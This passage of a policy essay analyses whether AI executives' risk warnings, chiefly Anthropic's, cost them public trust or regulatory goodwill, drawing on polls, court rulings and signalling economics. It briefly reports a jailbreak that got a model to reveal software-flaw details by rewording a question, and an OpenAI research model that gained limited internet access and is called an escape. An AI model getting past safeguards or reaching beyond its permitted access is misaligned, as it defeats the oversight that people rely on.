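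Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before September. YouGov (2026) found that 71% held this view in May. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a figure of 64% in October, from a poll by AP and the research centre NORC. There is no sign of a surge after September in these figures, though two polls by different pollsters can't establish a trend.

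### Who frightened the public?

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker argued that Amodei's warnings had helped drive the backlash against AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist*. That spring, The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) had similarly criticized Altman and Amodei for spending years switching between a future in which AI exterminates humanity and one in which it takes everybody's job, while ignoring what ordinary people worry about. But it also blamed the backlash on electricity bills, a weak job market for new graduates and the concentration of wealth.

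Amodei replied on August 15. He agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem, but he did not think that risk warnings from him or other leaders were the main cause. He called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote that ordinary people don't trust companies, governments or the tech industry and suspect them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He said the causes went back decades.

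This explanation is convenient for Amodei because it clears him of most of the blame. It does fit the low ratings of AI companies and the 65% of people in contested districts who agreed with a Navigator poll statement that AI chief executives belong to a "corrupt elite". The statement used loaded language about addictive products and political manipulation, and did not mention catastrophe. But decades-old distrust cannot easily explain why opinion of AI worsened between 2025 and 2026. Something must have changed, even if only that more people had begun to extend that distrust to the AI industry.

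Americans did grow more worried about jobs between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would probably reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 expecting job losses rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and that this group's view of AI worsened most. AI leaders may be partly to blame, since Amodei and others spent that year predicting mass unemployment. If so, their warnings about jobs backfired, not their warnings about extinction.

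Data centers are another likely explanation for the distrust. In May, 71% of Americans told Gallup they opposed one in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant, according to Platformer (2026). Opposition to data centers in Quinnipiac's polls rose by seven points between March and September, the largest increase in the table above. Data centers use a lot of electricity and make noise, so their neighbours have reasons to object regardless of what Amodei writes.

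Bad experiences with the products probably explain less of the recent change. Quinnipiac found in March that 76% of people thought they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. But that figure had barely changed since April 2025, so this distrust helps explain why AI is unpopular but not why it became less popular over that year.

Amodei's warnings may have influenced even the majority of Americans who are unfamiliar with him, since they may have heard his forecasts from a senator or a television presenter. Comparing people who have heard a lot about AI with people who have heard little cannot show whether warnings had an effect. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Warnings may have worried the first group, or people who were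 already worried may have read more about AI.

Polls repeated over time can rule out some explanations but can't identify a cause. National concern in Pew's polls has been flat since 2023, so warnings are unlikely to have steadily added to it, unless useful products or other good news cancelled out their effect. The September polls make a large and lasting shock unlikely. We can't tell from either set of polls what Americans would think of AI if its makers had issued no warnings, and a shift of two or three points caused by a warning could easily be hidden among the effects of layoffs, new models and electricity bills.

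### Trust through candour

Some people might trust a company more because it admits that its product is dangerous. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei seemed to be appealing to them on September 13, when he said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). No published poll appears to have tested whether Americans trust Anthropic more for its frankness.

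The September polls show that his message was popular. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, a Politico poll showed that most Americans believe AI leaders' warnings. Yet about a week later, 74% told Quinnipiac that they didn't trust those leaders. Many people must therefore believe the warning but distrust the people who give it, which makes sense if they blame those people for the danger. Lange reports that 73% think AI companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm, which fits that explanation.

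Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that candour of this kind backfires. Airlines learned, she writes, that a company which names a fear about itself does worse than one which says nothing, because people come to associate the word with the company. The comparison is imperfect because an airline that talks about crashes frightens its own passengers, who can fly with someone else, whereas switching chatbots would not protect anyone from extinction. Airlines can also rely on a long safety record, which AI companies lack.

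Amodei doubts that cheerful advertising would do any better. He wrote that most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and that "actually curing cancer" would work instead. He also admitted that the industry had not yet delivered on its promises (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). Anthropic's own survey gives him some reason to think a cure would help, since 48% of people put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose anything else. But an OpenAI employee replied that drug companies constantly produce new treatments and are still among the least trusted businesses. She wrote that people also judge a company by its prices, its lobbying and who ends up with the power.

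## Political and regulatory consequences for companies that warn

Distrust does little commercial harm to AI companies until governments act on it. Officials can cancel contracts, ban sales and delay construction. They can also write rules that favor one company over its competitors, and critics say Anthropic warns of catastrophe to get rules like these. Yet in 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic, forced two of its models off the market and investigated it. The warnings are only one possible cause, because Anthropic had also refused to allow certain military uses, built models that were unusually good at hacking, and had safety incidents.

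### Rules that hurt rivals more

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. A company can profit from capture through what economists call "raising rivals' costs." A rule can cost every company money and still help one of them if its competitors are less able to afford it.

Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.3% of revenue for a company that takes in $7 billion and 20% for a start-up that takes in $100 million. If the start-up closes and half of its revenue moves to the large company, the large company takes in an extra $50 million. If it keeps half of that as profit, it gains $25 million, which is $5 million more than the rule costs it. But if the rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up keeps its customers and the large company is $20 million worse off. So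 whether a warning could benefit a large company this way depends on the details of the rules that follow.

### Sacks's accusation

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark's warning set off the attack, but Sacks's main complaint was about state laws, and the columnist Dave Lee (2025) writes in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the frustration had been building for months.

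Clark called the accusation "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He defended the company's support for SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

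The exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic used SB 53 to crush start-ups. The law may still have given Anthropic a small advantage over its large competitors, because it made them publish the kind of document that Anthropic already published voluntarily. The advantage can't have been large, since publishing such a document costs a company like Google very little.

In August 2026, Sacks again accused Amodei of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily follow and that would eliminate both start-ups and open-source models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Exempting small companies does not fully protect open models, because no developer could comply with a rule that required it to monitor copies running on strangers'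 computers. Amodei said he wanted rules that left room for open models.

Kahn compares AI with restaurants, where rules can favour big companies somewhat without ending competition. Large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Very few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, however, so losing even one competitor would matter far more to Anthropic than to a restaurant chain.

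### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic's warnings did not keep it out of military work. In July 2025, two years after Amodei signed the statement on extinction, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year, $200 million agreement. The relationship later broke down over the terms of use.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply-chain risk, meaning a product that could endanger the military systems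 that depend on it. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon had acted under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports the first two rulings. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports the August ruling, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the September ruling.

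| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, California | Section 3252 | Blocks the designation for the time being |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Section 4713 | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| August 27 | Federal district court, California | Section 3252 | Strikes down the designation |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Section 4713 | Upholds the designation, 2–1 |

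Government lawyers argued that the California ruling did not affect the Washington case because the two designations were separate actions under separate laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The judges disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. In March the California judge, Rita Lin, said the Pentagon appeared to have retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. In August she concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company for criticizing the government. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which would be odd if it feared sabotage. The majority in Washington accepted the Pentagon's explanation that Claude's restrictions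 and the unsettled contract could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that is open about the limits it enforces is not a supply-chain risk under the law.

Even if Lin is right, the views that angered officials were about weapons, surveillance and the government's own conduct. Sam Altman had signed the same statement on extinction as Amodei, and the Pentagon did not blacklist OpenAI. Anthropic's refusal of Hegseth's terms therefore explains the designation much better than its warnings do. The warnings and the refusal may share a cause, since a company that thinks AI is very dangerous is more likely to restrict its use. But if Anthropic had kept that belief to itself and still refused the terms, it would probably have had the same dispute.

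### Two models off the market

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to the models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign nationals from its other users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

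Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the step unprecedented. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. This time it treated remote access to an AI model as an export, citing the risk that foreign military intelligence services would benefit.

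The immediate cause appears to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to media reports cited in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), researchers at Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, got Fable to reveal information about software flaws by rewording their question, and took the finding to the White House. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of models that write secure code.

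If they were right, Fable's abilities alone do not explain why the order named only Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not seriously alarmed and were continuing the quarrel over military uses. Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

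Anthropic's warnings may have mattered more here than in the Pentagon dispute. The Commerce Department had to claim an unacceptable risk to justify the order, and Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave that claim some basis in the public record. Anthropic had supplied much of that record in April, when it announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. A company that publishes evidence of danger to show that it is careful also gives officials grounds for a ban. But Britain's AI Security Institute had independently confirmed Mythos Preview's abilities, so officials would have had some evidence even if Anthropic had said less.

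OpenAI soon faced restrictions too. On June 26 it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. It said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the journalist Timothy Lee took the delay to GPT-5.6 as a sign that the government had not simply singled out Anthropic.

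The comparison is imperfect because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw products customers were already using, while it asked OpenAI to limit one not yet on sale. OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a company that resisted. Still, the restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that a powerful enough model will attract government control whether or not its maker is in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's models returned to general use on July 1.

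### The consumer-protection investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, said in late September it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement came amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency had subpoenaed both companies by October 15. Each 50-page subpoena covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing.

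On October 26, the day Anthropic's prospectus became public, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) sees this as apparent confirmation of the prospectus's prediction of disproportionate government scrutiny. But an FTC spokesperson told her that unnamed people at other AI companies had also received such demands. OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena, so the incidents are more likely than Anthropic's warnings to have prompted the demand.

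Warnings could still affect how the investigation ends, because the FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers. A company that has called its product dangerous is harder to accuse of hiding the danger. But a company that warns generally about extinction hasn't told customers that its model recently broke into somebody's computer system. Advertising itself as unusually careful may even hurt a company if the documents show that it was careless.

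Regulators also investigate AI companies over harms more ordinary than catastrophic risks. In June, several states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its chatbot's users, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026).

### Trump's answer to the call for a slowdown

President Trump responded directly to a warning in September. The day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Trump said that the dire predictions were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were describing things that would not happen, NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. He then wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China and thinks America will win it with as few rules as possible.

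Altman and Elon Musk had both backed Amodei's call, but in the post that Sunil quotes, Trump mocks only Amodei, for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". All three had said much the same thing, so the content of the warning can't explain why Trump singled out Amodei. Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration probably explain it.

The rejection did Anthropic no obvious commercial harm. Trump announced no new penalty, and without new rules the company avoids the cost of following them. Amodei lost an argument about policy, but this was a failed commercial strategy only if he wanted the rules to hold back his competitors rather than because he feared a catastrophe.

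### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic's clearest political gain is the exemption for smaller companies in SB 53, because few companies get to shape a law that will regulate them. But the exemption helps those smaller companies, so Anthropic mainly gained a way to answer its critics.

Anthropic has also kept its access to officials. In December 2025, seven weeks after Sacks's attack, its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) addressed competition with China, so the invitation is not evidence that senators wanted to hear about extinction risk. Anthropic also worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test its safeguards before releasing Fable 5.

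After the June order, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it hoped would become the basis for industry-wide rules. This scale comes closer than Anthropic's other proposals to what Sacks describes, since four large companies would be drafting standards that smaller ones might later have to meet. But Anthropic made the offer to end its trouble with the government, so it was prompted more by the order than by any warning.

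Foreign governments have listened to AI leaders too. A photograph in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* shows Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had both signed the 2023 statement, sitting beside Trump at a G7 meeting in France in June. Warnings may have made such meetings seem more urgent, although heads of government would probably want to meet the people who run the largest AI companies anyway. Partly because of the restrictions on Fable 5, Britain began studying how much it would suffer if it lost access to American models. A government that depends on a product has a reason to stay on good terms with its maker, but also a reason to find a substitute, and Britain has a £500 million fund for developing its own AI.

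### Data centers and local opposition

Town councils and county boards can also hurt AI companies by blocking the data centers that run their models. Developers cancelled a record number of data centers in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, according to Heatmap Pro figures cited in Axios's article on the "hate wave" against AI. Morgan Stanley analysts wrote that public pushback was "emerging as a binding constraint", meaning a limit that determines how much a company can build even if it has the money and chips to build more.

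The number of canceled data centers can reach a record even if opposition hasn't grown. If developers propose twice as many projects and the same share fail, cancellations will double. The investment bank Jefferies nevertheless told clients that the setbacks were "sapping confidence" among investors.

The investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei's warnings for some of this opposition, but the timing provides little support for his claim. The cancellations came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before the September calls for a slowdown. Local disputes often take months, so many of those behind the cancellations probably began in 2025. Opponents also mostly complain about other things, such as electricity bills.

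Worries about noise and higher bills explain opposition to a particular site better than fear of human extinction does, because building the data center in the next county instead would ease only the local worries. People may not always give their real reasons, though. Planning boards generally decide on matters such as noise, water and land use, so an opponent who is frightened of AI has good reason to talk about noise. Researchers could look for this hidden fear by comparing AI data centers with equally large cryptocurrency mines, which are also loud and use a lot of power. If residents fight the AI projects much harder, something other than noise and electricity must be bothering them.

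Even if warnings add to the opposition to data centers, the companies that warn bear only part of the harm. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta build many of the data centers, and Anthropic rents much of its computing power from others. A shortage would raise the prices Anthropic pays or slow its growth, but it would also affect competitors that had never warned about extinction.

### Whose goodwill counts

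Regulatory goodwill matters most to a company when officials decide case by case. Under a published rule, a company that officials dislike can still comply and keep selling. The Trump administration opposes AI regulation in principle but has repeatedly intervened with particular companies, which Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy". In August it reportedly completed a framework for the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Under such a system, a company's sales can depend on its relations with a few officials, and Anthropic's were worse than its competitors'. The White House responded with hostility to both Clark's essay and Amodei's September appeal, so Anthropic probably lost some goodwill there because of its warnings, though less than it lost by refusing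 Hegseth's terms.

Legislators who favour regulation have been friendlier. California passed SB 53 with Anthropic's support. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Anthropic had also opposed, though the margin suggests that senators had plenty of their own reasons. Garekar reports that Congress remains divided and has passed no major law on AI safety. Anthropic has so far gained invitations and a clause in a state law from legislators' goodwill, while administration officials were able to take its best models off the market in an evening.

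That balance could change under a president or Congress that wanted to regulate AI. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a law would better protect Anthropic against orders like the one in June, but it would also give officials a firmer legal basis for blocking the next Claude model.

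## Are the warnings cheap talk or costly signals?

Outsiders cannot check whether Dario Amodei fears AI as much as he says. Since the 1970s, economists have studied situations like this, in which one party knows something that others cannot check and stands to gain if they believe it. Their usual example is a job applicant. Cheap talk is a message that costs the sender nothing and commits them to nothing, and listeners can believe it only in some circumstances. A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked the belief in question.

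### What an act can reveal

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how employers could use education to identify productive applicants, even if students learned nothing useful. Suppose able workers produce 2 and other workers produce 1, and employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs able workers 0.5 in money and effort, but costs the others 1 because they find studying harder. If employers require 1.5 units, able workers get the education because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. The others don't, because it would cost them 1.5. Employers then find that their educated workers are the able ones.

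The same reasoning applies to a company that wants people to believe it takes catastrophe seriously. Let B be what the company gains if they believe it, c what an act costs a sincere company, and C what the same act costs an insincere one. The act reveals sincerity when:

c ≤ B ≤ C

Suppose B is 10 and the act is postponing a new model, which costs either company 14 in lost sales. The sincere company is afraid of what the model might do, so it values the extra time for safety work at 8. Its net cost c is therefore 6, while C is 14. Postponing the model would leave the sincere company 4 better off and the insincere one 4 worse off.

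Suppose the postponement itself also earns a company 7, whatever people think of the motive, perhaps because customers expect a more reliable product. The insincere company would then receive 10 + 7 and pay 14, so it would gain 3 by imitating the sincere one, and postponing would no longer show which company is sincere.

People may still learn something about a company's sincerity when it postpones a model. As insincere companies copy the postponement, people trust it less and B falls, until it reaches 7 and insincere companies no longer gain by copying. If B is proportional to people's confidence, they end up 70% sure that a company that postpones a model is sincere, provided they were less sure to begin with. The reward makes a sincere company harder to recognise, without making it less sincere.

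Amodei describes rewards of this kind. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that he sees a similar effect with some customers. He calls this a "race to the top". It may well spread good practices, but it succeeds when companies that care little about safety adopt them too, and a practice that every company adopts can't be used to identify the ones that care. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that applicants may praise a practice only because they want the job.

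### When talk is believable

*Cheap Talk*, a survey by Farrell and Rabin (1996), explains that cheap talk, which is costless and unverifiable, can inform a listener when the speaker has a reason to want the listener to know the truth. For example, two friends who want to meet have no reason to lie about where they will be.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much information talk can convey when the two sides' interests only partly agree. Suppose a company knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 10. Officials think every value is equally likely, and will choose precautions that match their best estimate. The company always wants precautions one point stronger than the danger warrants, perhaps because rules hold back its rivals. If officials believed exact figures, the company would add a point to each one, so officials should not believe them.

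A vaguer message can still work. In this example, the company can credibly tell officials whether the danger is above or below 3, but nothing more precise. Officials respond with precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 1.5 if the danger is below 3 and 6.5 if it is above. A company that knows the danger is exactly 3 would like precautions at 4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between them. It prefers 1.5 when the danger is lower and 6.5 when it is higher, so it never gains by lying. If the company wanted precautions 2.5 or more points too strong, officials could learn nothing from any message it sent.

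This is a reason to give little weight to the exact odds of disaster that executives quote, such as Amodei's 10% to 25%. Listeners may still learn something from a general claim that the danger is serious, if the speaker's interests are not too far from their own.

A public warning can be more believable because it has several audiences. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that having one audience can make a speaker more honest with another. In the table's invented example, a company knows whether its system is powerful and dangerous or ordinary. Investors who believe a warning pay more for the company's shares. The company gains less if the system is ordinary, because its products soon disappoint investors. Regulators who believe the warning impose rules that cost the company 7 in either case.

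| | Powerful, dangerous system | Ordinary system |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if investors believe the warning | +10 | +4 |
| Loss if regulators believe the warning | −7 | −7 |
| Result of a believed public warning | +3 | −3 |

The company would always claim to have a dangerous system if it could speak to investors alone, and an ordinary one if it could speak to regulators alone, so neither audience would learn anything. But when both are listening, only a company with a dangerous system gains from a warning, so both can believe it even though it costs nothing to send.

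In this example, a warning is informative only if the company expects to lose between 4 and 10 from regulation. At a loss of 2, a company with an ordinary system would warn too, and at 12 no company would warn. American officials have punished Anthropic mainly for things other than its warnings, and President Trump responded to the September warnings with mockery rather than new rules, so the fear of regulation may have been too weak to deter false warnings. A public warning in this example also shows only that the system is powerful, so a chief executive could give one truthfully without being afraid of the system.

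A second audience can also make honest communication harder. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) finds cases where a speaker is credible in private but not in public. For example, a company might admit to a security agency that its safeguards are failing, because both want to fix them, but deny it when customers are listening.

### *Decoding Intentions* and Altman's reaction

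In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper defines a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender will lose money, reputation or political standing by backing down. In Spence's model, by contrast, students pay for their education whether or not they have promised anything. The paper describes four kinds of cost.

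| Kind of cost | How the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break | Promising to test models |
| Sunk costs | Pays from the start and cannot get the money back | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Keeps paying in the future | Keeping account of how data centers use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Pays up front but can earn some of it back | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

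One of the paper's case studies compares OpenAI with Anthropic. The authors thought that researchers had received GPT-4's system card well, but that it had done less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety. The success of ChatGPT, released four months earlier, had overshadowed the system card. They praised Anthropic for holding back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. In their view, Anthropic had accepted installment costs to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused elsewhere.

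Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman reprimanded her in an email that the New York Times later saw. Futurism reports that he thought the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation into a data breach. He wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". He was probably right, since directors have good reasons to praise their own company and people notice when one criticizes it. His concern suggests that he thought a reputation for safety was valuable to OpenAI.

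The board fired Altman the following month, though he soon returned. According to Fortune (2024), Toner later said that matters had come to a head after the paper, but that the four directors who fired him had concluded after years of evasions that they couldn't believe what he told them. She has also said the press overplayed the paper's role.

Amodei has since said that holding Claude back lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. But Anthropic probably expected to give up much less at the time, since even OpenAI presented ChatGPT in 2022 as a low-key "research preview".

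### Grading what the companies have done

The companies gave up almost nothing by signing the 2023 statement on extinction, which contained no promise they could break. The table ranks the signing alongside later acts, roughly from the smallest sacrifice to the largest.

| Act | Cost to the company | How easily it can back out |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the 2023 statement | Almost none | There is nothing to back out of |
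| Publishing an essay | Some criticism | Easily, unless the essay makes a specific promise |
| Supporting a binding law | Small unless the law passes | Easily before the law passes, but hardly at all afterwards |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slower research after each major new model | Easily, because the company calls it an experiment |
| OpenAI's pause | 11 days of work on its most capable models | It can resume work but not recover the time |
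| Anthropic's staff transfers | Slower work on new models | It can move people back, with some disruption |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks on its next model | It can resume work but not recover the time |

The order is debatable, especially near the bottom, because neither company has published what its measures cost. An essay is cheap talk partly because it exposes its author to much less legal liability than a share prospectus would. It becomes more of a costly signal when it includes a promise that outsiders can check. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees.

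Supporting a bill may cost a company little if the bill is unlikely to pass. For example, if a bill would cost Anthropic $1 billion but has a 5% chance of becoming law, supporting it has an expected cost of only $50 million, and Anthropic could even gain if the rules hurt its competitors more. But some of Amodei's positions are hard to explain this way. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits over the harm it causes. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government's. A company that supported regulation mainly to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

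Promises are also cheap talk if a company can break them without much harm to its business. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its safety policy, citing competition and the lack of federal regulation. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) reports that the new policy lets the company release a model it considers dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, so customers do not seem to have punished it much.

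Critics say this was not the first such retreat. A summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of having given early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The company later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as among the most advanced. The impression was not a written commitment, but people who relied on it have a reason to discount the company's next assurance.

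Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz writes that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

From September 20 to October 1, 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These are real changes, and an 11-day pause matters when companies are competing closely. The pause shows that OpenAI took the incident seriously, but it doesn't show that its leaders fear extinction. A company that cared only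 about profit might also have paused, because another escape could have brought lawsuits and new restrictions.

### What Anthropic gave up in November

Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its own delay, which makes the measures Amodei announced on November 30 more informative about its beliefs. The company moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Ortutay reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

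Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan reports that it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has paused some model launches.

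Suppose the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue, recently running at about $68 billion a year, by 20%. Launching it six weeks late would then cost roughly $1.6 billion in sales. The true figure could be much lower, because Anthropic can use the idle computers to serve customers or run smaller experiments, and it may be able to make up some of the time later.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training regardless. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. That is reasonable, since Anthropic researchers have resigned in public, but an employee might see nothing wrong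 with a conveniently timed pause.

The training delay appears to have a small effect on safety because Anthropic's other research continues. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

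The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic keeps to it. Lifland's group estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The gain is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

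A measure can achieve little and still be a costly signal. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, analyses speakers who can back up their words by visibly wasting money, and a listener may learn something from the waste itself. But customers pay for most of the abilities that make a model dangerous, so if the six-week delay barely postpones the dangerous abilities, it may not postpone the profitable ones by much either. The company could still lose substantial revenue if a competitor launches a better model during the delay and wins customers who stay.

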